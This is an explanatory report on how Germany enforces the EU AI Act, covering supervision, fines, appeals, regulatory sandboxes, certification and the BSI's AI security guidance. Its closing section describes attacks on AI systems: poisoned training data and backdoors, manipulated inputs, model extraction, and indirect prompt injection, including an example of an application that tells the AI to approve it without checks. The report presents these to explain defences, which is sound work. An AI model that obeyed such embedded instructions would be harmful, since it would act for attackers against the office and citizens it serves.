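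For high-risk systems, the AI Act also gives the agency full access to the documentation and to the data the developer used for training and testing. The agency can access source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and only after it has exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. Starting with the data also makes technical sense, because bias in a machine learning system usually comes from the data, and the source code may contain nothing more revealing than instructions for training a model.

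The agency must keep trade secrets confidential. It may share them with other authorities when their tasks strictly require it. An inspector who finds that the software stores applicants' health data, for example, can tell the data protection authority.

### Corrective orders and withdrawal

Before the agency issues an order, it must normally give the companies at least ten working days to comment. It can skip this step if the matter is urgent.

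If the authority finds a violation, it orders the responsible company to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority may set the deadline, but the AI Act allows at most 15 working days, and other EU product laws may require a shorter period. This is demanding for a developer that has to retrain a model on better data, but reasonable for a prohibited function, which the developer can often just switch off.

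The agency can direct its order at the company using the software instead of the developer. If the software is sound but the logistics company lets it reject people without human review, contrary to the instructions, the agency can order the company to change its procedure. Other customers could keep using the same product.

If the developer does not act, the agency can ban sales in Germany or withdraw the software. When the problem extends beyond Germany, the agency must inform the Commission and the other member states. Under § 7 of the KI-MIG, it sends this notice through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which already handles such warnings for other products. The other member states and the Commission then have three months to object to a German ban, or 30 days if the ban concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and authorities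 across the EU must take similar steps. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

A complaint in Hamburg could therefore lead to a product's removal from the whole European market. The applicant would still not get the job, and the AI Act does not require the employer to reconsider her application.

### How large the fine can be

The agency can issue a corrective order, which governs future conduct, and impose a fine for past violations. The AI Act sets three ceilings for fines, each consisting of a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups.

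A developer with a turnover of 900 million euros that sold software for reading applicants' emotions could be fined up to 63 million euros, because seven per cent of its turnover is more than the fixed amount of 35 million. For a small developer with a turnover of 20 million euros, the special rule applies the lower amount, so the ceiling is seven per cent of turnover, or 1.4 million euros. Without that rule, the ceiling would be 35 million euros, which is more than the firm's entire turnover.

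| Violation | Fixed amount or share of turnover | Ceiling at 900 million euros turnover | Ceiling for a small firm at 20 million euros turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | 35 million euros or 7% | 63 million euros | 1.4 million euros |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, including transparency | 15 million euros or 3% | 27 million euros | 600,000 euros |
| False, incomplete or misleading information to an authority | 7.5 million euros or 1% | 9 million euros | 200,000 euros |

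The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise also counts linked companies, so a large group cannot normally get the lower ceiling by selling its software through a small subsidiary. The ceilings are not typical fines. When it sets a fine, the agency must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company acted on purpose and whether it cooperated.

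Germany has added a separate and much smaller fine. According to the Bundestag's *Umsetzung von EU-Vorgaben im Bereich der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026), the bill provided for up to 50,000 euros for breaches of certain duties to cooperate with authorities, and § 15 of the published act keeps this amount. The fine applies to developers of high-risk systems who refuse to hand over documents or give access to logs, and to testing bodies that fail to report to the authorities. It also applies to the missing explanations mentioned above and to certain failures to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights.

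Refusing to answer would be a poor strategy for a developer, even though the fine is much lower than for lying. A developer with a turnover of 900 million euros could be fined 50,000 euros for refusing, about half an hour's revenue, and nine million for lying. But it must also demonstrate on request that its high-risk system complies, and breaching that duty carries a fine of up to 15 million euros or three per cent of turnover.

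The smaller fine is also of little use at present, because the duties to hand over documents and logs are part of the high-risk rules, which the Omnibus postponed. § 15 refers to the AI Act as it stood on 13 June 2024, before that change, but a court would hardly let an authority punish a company for neglecting a duty that EU law does not yet impose. Until December 2027, the agency can use its general powers to demand information and enforce its demands with penalty payments under ordinary administrative law.

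German authorities cannot fine public bodies under these rules. If a federal office broke the AI Act when recruiting staff, the Bundesnetzagentur would normally have to inform the office's supervisory body and let that body comment before taking measures. The Bundesnetzagentur could then order the office to stop. The lack of fines leaves a gap in enforcement, because the state makes many of the most serious decisions about people, from asylum to welfare.

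### Appealing

A company can challenge an order and a fine, but it has to do so by different routes.

The company can file an objection to an order with the Bundesnetzagentur and then sue in the administrative court. Under general German law, both suspend the order, so the company could keep using the software in the meantime. The agency can prevent this by ordering immediate enforcement, but it has to give reasons, and the company can ask the court to restore the suspension.

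The KI-MIG removes the automatic suspension for orders from BaFin and for certain orders concerning AI in medical devices and radio equipment. A bank that BaFin tells to stop using its credit scoring software must therefore obey while it sues, unless a court intervenes. When the Bundesnetzagentur acts as the default supervisor, it must justify the urgency of immediate enforcement case by case. This difference seems hard to defend for prohibited practices, which can harm applicants at least as quickly as a faulty credit score harms borrowers.

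The law on regulatory offences governs fines. If the company objects and the agency upholds the fine, the case goes through the public prosecutor to the local court, which can review the facts and the amount. The KI-MIG lets the prosecutor drop the case only if the agency agrees. It also suspends the rule that normally ties a company's fine to an offence by one of its managers. This should help in AI cases, where several teams may have contributed to an illegal function without anyone in management ordering it.

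The act does not assign large fines to a special court. A challenge to a 63 million euro fine from the Bundesnetzagentur would therefore start in the local court in Bonn, where the agency is based. Under German data protection law, challenges to fines above 100,000 euros go to a regional court instead.

The applicant has no part in either appeal unless a court decides to involve her. If the agency drops the case, she might try to sue it, but she would first have to persuade a court that the AI Act gives her a personal right to more than proper handling of her complaint.

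### When a general-purpose model is involved

The Munich developer may not have trained its own model. Many firms send text to a language model run by another company and build only the application around it. The responsible authority then depends on who made the model and who made the application.

If the developer rents a model from another company, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the ranking software and the AI Office supervises the model. Only the AI Office may demand documents about the model from its maker, evaluate whether the model complies with the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, or fine the maker for breaking that chapter. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to impose such fines of up to 15 million euros or three per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

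This division can delay a case if, for example, the tests show that the software ranks women lower but the developer says the cause lies in a model it cannot inspect. If the Bundesnetzagentur has made every reasonable effort but cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant, and can force the model's maker to provide it. A national authority may also ask the Commission to use its other powers over models where this is necessary and proportionate.

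The request does not remove the developer's responsibility. From December 2027, a company that sells recruitment software must make sure the software meets the high-risk rules, even if the company rented the most important part.

If the model's maker also sells the ranking software, the AI Office supervises both. The original AI Act gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems, and the Omnibus made it the only supervisor of most of them. The same applies to a ranking function on a very large platform such as LinkedIn. The Bundesnetzagentur can then investigate the Hamburg company's use of the software but cannot order the maker to change it.

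The most common case may be a personnel manager who copies 50 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five, although the chatbot's maker did not offer it for recruitment. From December 2027, a company that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can itself become the provider and take on all provider duties, including technical documentation and risk management. Few personnel departments are likely to know this, and it is hard to see how they would comply. The Bundesnetzagentur would supervise them.

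The KI-MIG requires the Bundesnetzagentur to forward complaints to the responsible German authorities but does not mention forwarding them to the AI Office in Brussels when that office is responsible. The agency can presumably do so anyway, and this would be sensible because an applicant who receives a rejection letter cannot be expected to know who trained the model behind it.

### The record since July 2026

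On 29 July 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur said that it would receive and process complaints from then on. By early October, ten weeks after it became the main supervisor, it had apparently published no figures on AI complaints and announced no proceedings or fines under the AI Act.

It is too early to conclude much from this. An investigation with tests, a hearing and a deadline for corrections would probably take longer than ten weeks, and the agency does not have to announce every case it opens. The agency also has few duties to enforce before December 2027, and the companies most likely to break the bans have good reason to hide their violations.

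The staff shortage is better documented. Moraht (2026) reported in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* on 26 August that the government planned no further posts in the agency's services and platforms area, and that the gap between its staff and its calculated needs had become huge. The agency has also supervised online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act since 2024, took on the Data Act this year, and is due to take on a law on political advertising. It is therefore doubtful that all 43 posts the government estimated for the KI-MIG exist.

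In slides for a business webinar, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025) listed expertise and staff among the challenges of the new system. In the first Bundestag debate in March 2026, the Left Party's Sonja Lemke called the AI Act toothless if nobody could enforce it, and her party called for more posts at the agency.

Market surveillance authorities must report to the Commission every year on prohibited practices and the measures they took, but the KI-MIG does not require the Bundesnetzagentur to publish its complaint figures. The yearly report to the Bundestag covers only the work of the agency's independent chamber. Since the agency receives the original or a copy of every complaint, it could publish national figures by sector with little extra work, and these would be the best early sign of where people think AI is harming them.

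### Whether data protection authorities matter more

Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, a blog article from a data protection consultancy, argues that data protection authorities are usually more important than the Bundesnetzagentur for firms that use AI. The consultancy has an interest in this claim, but it is largely right for now.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any company that feeds personal data into an AI system, whether or not the system is high-risk. The rejected applicant can ask the logistics company what data it holds about her. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a score can itself be such a decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. Article 22 may therefore also apply when an employer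 invites only the top ten applicants on an automatically ranked list.

Slides published by BIHK, the association of Bavarian chambers of industry and commerce, describe a kind of applicant screening that data protection supervisors consider permissible. The software only makes suggestions, trained staff make the final decision, and nobody can skip the manual step. Supervisors can already check these conditions, while the corresponding duty of human oversight in the AI Act does not apply until December 2027.

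The applicant also has a stronger position under the GDPR. The data protection authority must tell her the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months, and she can go to court if it does not. Small firms also face a higher possible fine. The GDPR's upper ceiling is 20 million euros or four per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, with no reduced ceiling for small firms. A developer with a turnover of 20 million euros could in theory be fined 20 million euros under the GDPR, compared with 1.4 million for a prohibited practice under the AI Act.

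The federal data protection commissioner has a record of enforcement, as Dr. Web's *11.824 Beschwerden, 45 Millionen Strafe* (2026) shows. In 2025 she received 11,824 submissions, 36 per cent more than the year before, carried out 80 on-site inspections and took 129 supervisory measures. Her office also fined Vodafone 45 million euros for failing to control its contractors properly and for weak security in a login process. But these figures cover data protection as a whole, and the Vodafone case was not about AI.

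She would not handle the Hamburg case either, because the Länder commissioners supervise most private firms' use of personal data (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2024). Their offices are also busy. Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner, for example, reported that sharply rising complaints and more complex work were taking up all of the office's capacity (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2026).

The claim is weaker for companies that develop AI. A data protection authority can stop unlawful processing of personal data, but it does not check a product's technical documentation or take the product off the European market. Some AI systems, such as one that controls pressure in a gas network, may use hardly any personal data. After December 2027, recruitment software and other high-risk systems will face both kinds of supervision. Most firms will probably still hear from a data protection authority first,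 because they all hold personal data about staff or customers and many will never use a high-risk system.

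## Helping firms test and certify AI systems

Most small firms will get advice from the Bundesnetzagentur long before it investigates them. Suppose a start-up in Kassel with eight employees and no lawyer is developing an app that checks photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer. Before it can sell the app, it has to find out which rules apply, test the software and get an independent body to approve it.

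### A first estimate from the Service Desk

The start-up would probably begin with the AI Service Desk, a website that the Bundesnetzagentur (2025) launched on 3 July 2025, a year before it could enforce the AI Act. The site answers common questions, and its main tool is a questionnaire called the compliance compass.

According to slides the Bundesnetzagentur presented in September 2025, the questionnaire takes less than 15 minutes. It asks whether the product is an AI system that the AI Act covers, whether the Act bans it, whether it is high-risk and whether transparency duties apply. Each question comes with a short explanation and a reference to the relevant article. At the end, the user learns which of these categories the system seems to fall into.

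The mole app should be classified as high-risk, because diagnostic software is normally a medical device that needs an independent check before sale. But if the founders describe it as a skincare app, they may get a lower risk classification. *Risky Business Safe Bets*, the appliedAI Institute's study of German AI start-ups, found that missing context and detail limited fully automatic risk classification and made manual checks harder.

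The result has no legal force. The agency calls it a first assessment in its slides, and the law firm HÄRTING calls it a rough categorisation in *The service desk of the Federal Network Agency*. The start-up remains responsible for classifying its app correctly, and an authority that disagrees can still issue an order. A saved copy of the answers might help the start-up show that it did not break the rules on purpose, which matters when an authority sets a fine.

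Firms can write to the desk with questions, but § 12 of the KI-MIG, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, provides only general information and guidance for them. Only public bodies can get advice on how to classify a particular system, and only if the responsible federal or Land ministry has signed an agreement with the agency and covers the cost and the staff positions. The agency must publish the main reasons for its advice, so firms with similar products can read them.

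### Getting into the sandbox

A firm with a harder question can apply to an AI regulatory sandbox, where it can develop and test a system under an authority's guidance for a limited time. The KI-MIG requires the Bundesnetzagentur to run at least one, and other AI authorities may run their own. On 29 July 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur still described its sandbox as yet to be established. Under the Omnibus, it has until August 2027 to set one up.

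The European Commission must also adopt common rules for all sandboxes. It invited comments on a draft until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes*. It had not adopted them by April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* reports that, under the draft, small and medium-sized firms take part for free and larger ones may have to pay. Only systems that are not yet on the market or that a firm is changing significantly are eligible.

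Small firms and start-ups with a registered office or branch in the EU have priority. The KI-MIG extends this priority to universities, their spin-offs and research institutes if doing so helps bring applied research to market. The authority should decide on an application within three months.

There will probably be more applicants than places. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), by ZEVEDI, a research network of universities in Hesse, has the most detailed proposal for choosing among them. It recommends admitting a firm only if its legal question also matters to others and a lawyer could not simply answer it. The product should be advanced enough to test but not so finished that the firm can no longer change it. The appliedAI Institute would also give priority to systems that are useful to society.

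The mole app might qualify if it kept learning from new photographs after its approval, because many medical device makers would like to know when such a product needs a new check. If the founders only wanted to know whether their app was high-risk, they should be sent back to the Service Desk.

### Data, fines and the exit report

The start-up and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan with objectives, a timetable, methods and safeguards. The authority then explains which requirements it expects the product to meet and helps identify risks, but it does not act as the start-up's lawyer. It can suspend the work if it finds serious risks to health or fundamental rights that cannot be reduced.

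Article 59 of the AI Act allows participants to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. A hospital's old photographs of moles might be suitable, because the rule covers projects of substantial public interest in fields such as health, energy and public administration. The firm must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the personal data in a separate protected environment and delete it afterwards. It may not use the data to make decisions about the patients. The Munich developer from the earlier example could hardly use Article 59 to train its software on old job applications, because recruitment is not one of the listed fields.

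The data protection authority, not the Bundesnetzagentur, judges whether a project meets these conditions. For a private firm in Kassel, that authority would normally be the Hessian commissioner.

Participants also get some protection from fines. If the start-up follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaking the AI Act in the sandbox. The protection extends to other laws, such as the GDPR, if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the project and gave guidance. But the start-up remains liable for damage, so if the app wrongly classifies a test user's melanoma as harmless, she can still sue. The legal appendix to ZEVEDI's *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“* (2026) warns that the value of the protection depends on how well the parties document their work.

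At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did and learned, and confirms the activities in writing if the firm asks. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the independent testers of products, must take the report into account in the firm's favour, but it does not replace their approval. The start-up could reuse much of the report in its technical documentation, which may be the report's greatest practical value. With the firm's consent, the authority can publish the report so that competitors can learn from it.

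### What the pilot found

In May 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur, the Hessian digital ministry and the federal data protection commissioner began a seven-month simulation of a sandbox with two start-ups developing medical devices. The sandbox phase lasted about five months, and each start-up followed its own schedule instead of a sandbox plan. The organisers also consulted professional associations, other authorities and people running similar projects elsewhere in Germany.

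The participants mostly worked on how the AI Act overlaps with medical device law and the GDPR. They did not test any software, because both products were at an early stage and neither firm had test data it could use without legal risk. One result was a detailed roadmap for meeting the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation together, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026). A firm like the one in Kassel could use the roadmap without entering a sandbox.

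ZEVEDI, which accompanied the project and wrote its final report, found that firms often expected more help than the authorities could legally give. It recommended explaining this limit at the outset, settling confidentiality in advance and grouping projects by how far along the product is. The two firms benefited modestly from access to a network of experts who could tell them which authority was responsible for what under a law with many exceptions.

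The pilot provides little evidence that sandboxes work. Two firms from one industry are a small sample, and nobody compared them with firms without such help. The simulation could not test the reuse of personal data or the protection from fines, the two legal advantages that a firm cannot get from a consultant. ZEVEDI also receives funding from the Hessian ministry that helped run the project, so its report is not an independent evaluation.

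Another drawback of choosing medical devices was that the existing medical device authorities supervise these products under the KI-MIG, so the Bundesnetzagentur would run a sandbox for firms that a different authority will inspect. Unless that authority also takes part, the start-up could leave with an exit report from an agency that will not assess its app.

ZEVEDI left open how to treat competitors fairly. If a second firm with a similar app applies a year later, officials will still know what the first firm showed them but must not pass on its secrets. Firms could also seek out the most lenient authority in the EU, as the European Parliamentary Research Service warns, because member states will give their sandboxes different resources.

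### Testing in the real world

A firm can also test a high-risk system on real people before it goes on sale. If the test takes place in a sandbox, it is part of the supervised project. Otherwise, the firm must send a test plan to the responsible market surveillance authority, which approves the plan if it meets the conditions in Article 60 of the AI Act.

If a firm receives no answer within 30 days after its test plan arrives, § 14 of the published KI-MIG treats the test as approved. The rule covers the areas in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, and products such as medical devices. The Act would have let Germany require explicit approval instead.

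Suppose the Munich developer wants to test a new version of its ranking software on real applicants, and the Bundesnetzagentur receives its plan on 1 March. If the developer has heard nothing by the end of 31 March, it may start. The wording suggests that any reply, even a request for missing documents, would prevent automatic approval.

The other conditions still apply. The test may normally last no more than six months and can be extended once for the same length of time. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the software's recommendations, and applicants must give informed consent, which they can withdraw at any time without disadvantage. Consent is a weak protection in recruitment, because someone who badly needs a job may not dare to refuse. The agency can inspect the test and stop it.

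The 30-day rule protects small firms from slow officials, which is reasonable because a start-up may run out of money while it waits. But when the agency is short of staff, the rule may let people take part in tests that no official has examined. It would be safer to limit the rule to tests that cannot seriously harm anyone. The agency could at least publish how many tests began without an answer.

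### Approving the testers

Most high-risk systems will not go to an outside tester. In the Annex III areas other than biometrics, the provider checks its own system and declares that it complies, so the Munich developer can certify its own ranking software. Medical device law requires the mole app to go to a notified body. For biometric systems such as face recognition, the provider can do the check itself only if it fully applies recognised European standards or specifications.

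A testing company becomes a notified body in two stages. First, a public body assesses whether it has the necessary expertise and is independent of the firms whose products it tests. A notifying authority then gives it permission to test and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The permission takes effect only if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if the company relies on evidence other than an accreditation certificate. The authority can grant the permission for a limited time or reserve the right to revoke it.

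| AI system | Who assesses the testing company | Who notifies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and most other products in Annex I, Section A | The bodies that already do so under product law | The existing authority for that product, such as the ZLG, a joint office of the Länder, for medical devices |
| AI in cableways | The bodies that already do so | An authority chosen by the Länder |
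| Biometric systems in Annex III | DAkkS, the national accreditation body | The BSI for now, later the authority under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Other systems in Annex III | Nobody, because the provider checks its own system | Nobody |

Germany does not yet seem to have an official count of bodies approved for AI, so it is hard to say whether there will be enough. Providers of biometric systems need these bodies by December 2027 and makers of regulated products by August 2028. There is some reason to worry, because when stricter EU rules required medical device manufacturers to renew their certificates, there were too few notified bodies to handle the applications, and the EU had to extend the deadlines in 2023. The same bodies will now have to find staff who can also judge training data.

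A shortage of notified bodies would hurt the Kassel start-up more than a large manufacturer, which already has a contract with one and can cover its costs during a long delay. An exit report might shorten the assessment, but it would not help the start-up find a notified body with time to do it.

### Promoting and policing

An agency that helps firms may find it hard to punish them. Officials who have spent months improving a product could be reluctant to admit later that it breaks the law, and their superiors may want success stories. Firms worry that an honest question to the Service Desk could draw an inspector's attention. The KI-MIG's provisions on the desk and the sandbox do not forbid inspectors to use what a firm has disclosed there. ZEVEDI also saw possible tensions between a sandbox's regulatory and innovation mandates, and thought authorities could ease them by getting firms to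 change their projects early.

The KI-MIG only partly separates advice from supervision. The Bundesnetzagentur runs the main sandbox, while other authorities supervise AI in medical devices and finance. The conflict is greater for private recruitment and education software, where the Bundesnetzagentur both runs the sandbox and supervises. It is greatest for police biometrics, because when such a system needs an outside check before the Federal Police use it, the AI Act requires the market surveillance authority to act as the notified body. The Bundesnetzagentur's independent chamber would therefore approve the system and then supervise it.

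Defenders of the combined role argue that many small firms break complicated rules because they do not understand them. A start-up that learns in time that its training photographs show mostly light skin can collect better ones. A fine two years later would come too late for patients whose cancer the app had missed. Supervisors also learn how products work before they have to judge them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists better policy, compliant products and safer consumers as the main benefits of sandboxes. These are still expected benefits, since no German AI sandbox has yet produced results that could confirm them.

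The case for advice seems stronger until the high-risk duties apply, because the agency has much to explain to firms and little to enforce. After December 2027, it should use separate staff to advise a firm and to investigate it, with a written rule on what they may tell each other. This would cost far less than a second authority, although separating the staff would be difficult with so few specialists.

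ZEVEDI suggests measuring a sandbox by how long projects take, how satisfied participants are, whether others can reuse the guidance and what everyone has learned. A sandbox could do well on all of these even if its participants' products were unlawful. A more useful measure would compare the faults inspectors find in participants' products with those in products from suitable applicants who did not get a place. If places were scarce, the agency could make this comparison fair by drawing lots among equally good applicants.

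Fewer serious faults among participants would support defenders of the combined role. If participants had as many faults as other firms but received fewer orders for them, the agency would probably be too lenient with firms it had advised. If firms with difficult products stayed away and told independent researchers they feared an investigation, that would also count against the combined role.

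## Securing AI systems against attack

The body that tests the Kassel start-up's mole app will have to check its resistance to attack as well as the accuracy of its diagnoses. An attacker could tamper with the photographs used to train the app, or query it repeatedly to extract information about the patients in them. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand such attacks and names the main kinds, but it does not explain how to test a defence.

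The BSI works on such tests and defences, but nearly everything it publishes about them is advice. Slides by the BSI (2025) list separate teams for test criteria, for the security of AI systems and for attacks that use AI.

### Four kinds of attack

A programmer writes the rules of conventional software, so an expert can read them and look for mistakes. A machine learning model derives its own rules from examples and stores them as millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. An attacker can therefore influence the model through its training examples and inputs, sometimes without breaking into a computer. The BSI's guide for developers, *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell*, describes such practical attacks and possible defences.

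An attacker who poisons training data adds false or specially prepared examples. If someone added pictures of melanomas labelled as harmless, the mole app could learn to overlook them. A more careful attacker would leave a backdoor that lets the app work normally until a certain mark appears in a picture. The developer can control who may change the data, record where each picture came from and have doctors check a sample. But if 50 of 100,000 pictures are bad, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time. The developer also has little control if it starts from another company's model and cannot inspect the data used to train it.

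Other attackers manipulate the inputs to a finished system rather than its training. They may put stickers on a stop sign or alter a digital image too slightly for a person to notice. Developers can train the model on manipulated examples, check inputs for anomalies or compare camera images with a second source, such as a map. Training on known manipulations protects less well against new ones and can make the model less accurate on ordinary images.

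A third danger is that a model leaks data or is copied. Someone who sends a model enough questions can build another that imitates it, or find out whether a particular person's data was used in training. Language models also sometimes repeat passages from their training text. The provider can limit the number of queries, give less detailed answers, remove personal data before training or add statistical noise during it. However, query limits can also hinder legitimate users such as hospitals, which may send as many queries as an attacker, and the noise tends to reduce accuracy most for rare cases. In the mole app, these might be the rare cancers that doctors most need help with.

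Hidden instructions are a particular problem for language models because a model receives its operator's instructions and the text it processes in the same form, and cannot reliably tell them apart. If a web page or email contains a sentence that looks like an order, the model may follow it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. CISPA, an IT security research centre in Saarbrücken, described it in a report in February 2023. Its researchers had informed OpenAI and Microsoft, but the companies could not fully fix the problem at the time. The BSI also addressed the subject in a position paper.

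Securing AI systems against attack is still an unsolved problem. According to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, the BSI warned that even leading AI providers had difficulty defending their models. The agency classifies hidden instructions as evasion attacks, its term for inputs that get around a model's safeguards.

### What the BSI's guidance is for

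An office that is still deciding whether to use a chatbot or image generator can start with *Generative AI Models*, which Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024) wrote for the BSI. The first version appeared in May 2023. In April 2024 the BSI put the countermeasures for language models into one chapter, because many of them help against several risks, and added a table that matches measures with risks. A later version also covers image and video generators. The BSI says the paper is meant to raise basic awareness and can be the starting point for a risk analysis, which the office still has to do itself.

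Developers who collect training data can use QUAIDAL, a catalogue from mid-2025. The AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant and, as far as possible, correct and complete. QUAIDAL turns these requirements into building blocks, measures and metrics, according to Computer & Automation's *Methodological Guide to Data Quality in AI Systems*. It contains ten quality criteria and 143 metrics and methods, according to heise online's *Data quality*. The Kassel start-up, for instance, could calculate what share of its photographs shows dark skin and compare this with the share of dark-skinned patients among those who will use the app.

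QUAIDAL deals mainly with documentation and data management, which help against poisoning because a developer who knows where every picture came from can remove a compromised batch. They help less against plausible but mislabelled pictures from a trusted supplier.

*Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, published in November 2025, is for people who build applications on language models, including developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities, as Paganini (2025) notes in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*. The BSI compiled the findings from public sources, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), so its contribution is to organize existing knowledge. The paper comes with a checklist.

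ayedo's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, an article on a cloud company's website, lists three measures that the BSI suggests as a starting point. The operator should give the model as few rights to act as possible. It should label data and actions, for example by whether they come from a trusted source, and keep track of the reasons for an action. And it should use structured prompts, which mark clearly where the operator's instructions end and outside text begins. These measures make attacks more expensive but do not make a system immune. Structured prompts are probably the weakest of the three, because the model still has to respect the marking. Limited rights work even when the model has been fooled.

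In *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the BSI and France's ANSSI apply the same idea to whole systems. Zero trust means planning as if an attacker had already got in, and giving every person, device and program only the rights it needs, as NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published* explains. The agencies recommend limiting access rights, making the system's decisions transparent and having people supervise critical decisions. ANSSI's page dates from May 2026, but Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reported the paper in August 2025, although it mistook the French partner for the data protection authority CNIL.

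The newest document is for buyers and sets out the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of the parts in an AI system. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 states and the European Commission published it on 12 May 2026, and the BSI and the Italian agency ACN led the work. IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme* describes seven groups of information, covering the system, its models and data, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used model, a hospital with such a list can check in minutes whether its software contains that model.

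For each model file, the list can include a hash value, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint proves that the hospital received the file its supplier meant to send, but the fingerprint would also match if the supplier's model already contained a backdoor. The G7 agencies say that the list cannot secure the supply chain without other tools. The list is also voluntary, as Dr. Web points out, so for now a buyer has to negotiate for it.

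In 2025 the BSI also published two catalogues for particular users, one on generative AI in the federal administration and one on AI in finance. Its guidance for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, is less advanced. According to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines*, a spokesperson said in 2026 that the BSI was still working on security criteria and good practice for agents, and advised that only IT experts use the agent service OpenClaw.

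| Publication | Edition | What a user does with it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI Models* | First issued in 2023, extended since | Decide whether and how to use generative AI | Advisory |
| QUAIDAL | 2025 | Check and document training data | Advisory, but supports binding duties under the AI Act |
| *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* | November 2025 | Protect an application built on a language model | Advisory |
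| Zero trust paper with ANSSI | August 2025 | Design the system around a language model | Advisory |
| Coding assistants paper with ANSSI | 2024 | Set rules for programmers who use AI | Advisory |
| Catalogues for federal administration and finance | 2025 | Check AI in these two sectors | Advisory |
| Bill of materials for AI, with the G7 | May 2026 | Ask a supplier what a system contains | Voluntary |
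| AIC4 | February 2021 | Commission or read an audit of an AI cloud service | Voluntary |
| A5 | Draft of July 2026 | Comment on a future audit framework | Draft |

Advice can become compulsory if a rule refers to it. For example, C5, the BSI's catalogue for cloud security, began as a voluntary standard. Since 2024, German social law has normally allowed doctors and health insurers to process patient data in the cloud only if the provider has a C5 audit report. A public buyer could also write any of these documents into a contract.

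### An assistant that reads incoming email

Suppose a federal office that pays benefits receives 400 emails a day. It wants an assistant built on a language model to summarise each one, find the sender's file and draft a reply.

Slides for municipal IT staff on the website of the Deutscher Landkreistag, the association of German rural districts, give the example of a building application containing text that instructs the AI to approve it without further checks. According to the slides, such an attack is especially dangerous when the system can see sensitive information, reads untrusted content and has a channel to the outside world. The benefits office's assistant would meet all three conditions, because it would have access to case files, read emails from strangers and send replies.

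The office has to read emails from strangers as part of its job, but it can restrict the other two conditions. Ordinary software, not the language model, should find the file by its case number and open only that one. The assistant should be able to read the file but not change it. Because anyone can fake an email's sender, replies should go to the address already in the file. The assistant should not open links or load images from the internet, because even a request for an image can carry information out.

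The office can label everything from an email as untrusted and program the software around the assistant to refuse any action based only on that text. If an email asks for a change of bank account, the assistant can tell an official about the request but cannot carry it out.

A filter that looks for suspicious wording is useful but not enough. If it stops 99 per cent of attacks and an attacker sends 100 independent variations, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent. With the restrictions in place, an email that gets through can no longer reach other people's files and can normally do no more than distort the summary of the attacker's own case.

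That is still a problem when money depends on the summary. The BSI and ANSSI advise leaving the decision to a person, who must then read the original email as well as the summary. If five officials share the 400 emails and need three minutes for each, the work takes each official four hours a day. The office could save time by reading originals only when a payment or a right is at stake and relying on summaries for questions about opening hours. This seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the assistant does not sort the emails into the two groups.

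The catalogue on generative AI in the federal administration is the obvious BSI document for this office. An assistant that only sorts and drafts probably would not count as high-risk under the AI Act. If it also assessed who is entitled to essential benefits, it would be high-risk, and the duty to protect it under Article 15 would apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

### What an auditor checks

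Most customers of a cloud service cannot inspect it themselves, so they depend on someone else's examination. The BSI wrote the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4), which extends C5, for such examinations. An auditor hired by the cloud provider examines the service and writes a report, which customers read before deciding whether to use the service.

Criterion SR-02 in the BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4) builds on a C5 criterion that requires systematic risk management, and adds that this risk management must consider attacks specific to AI. If a company offered insurers a cloud service that sorts scanned letters, an auditor would probably ask for the list of attacks the company had considered, its estimate of how likely and how harmful each one was, and the measures it had chosen. The auditor might then pick one measure, such as a limit on queries,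 and check whether it is switched on.

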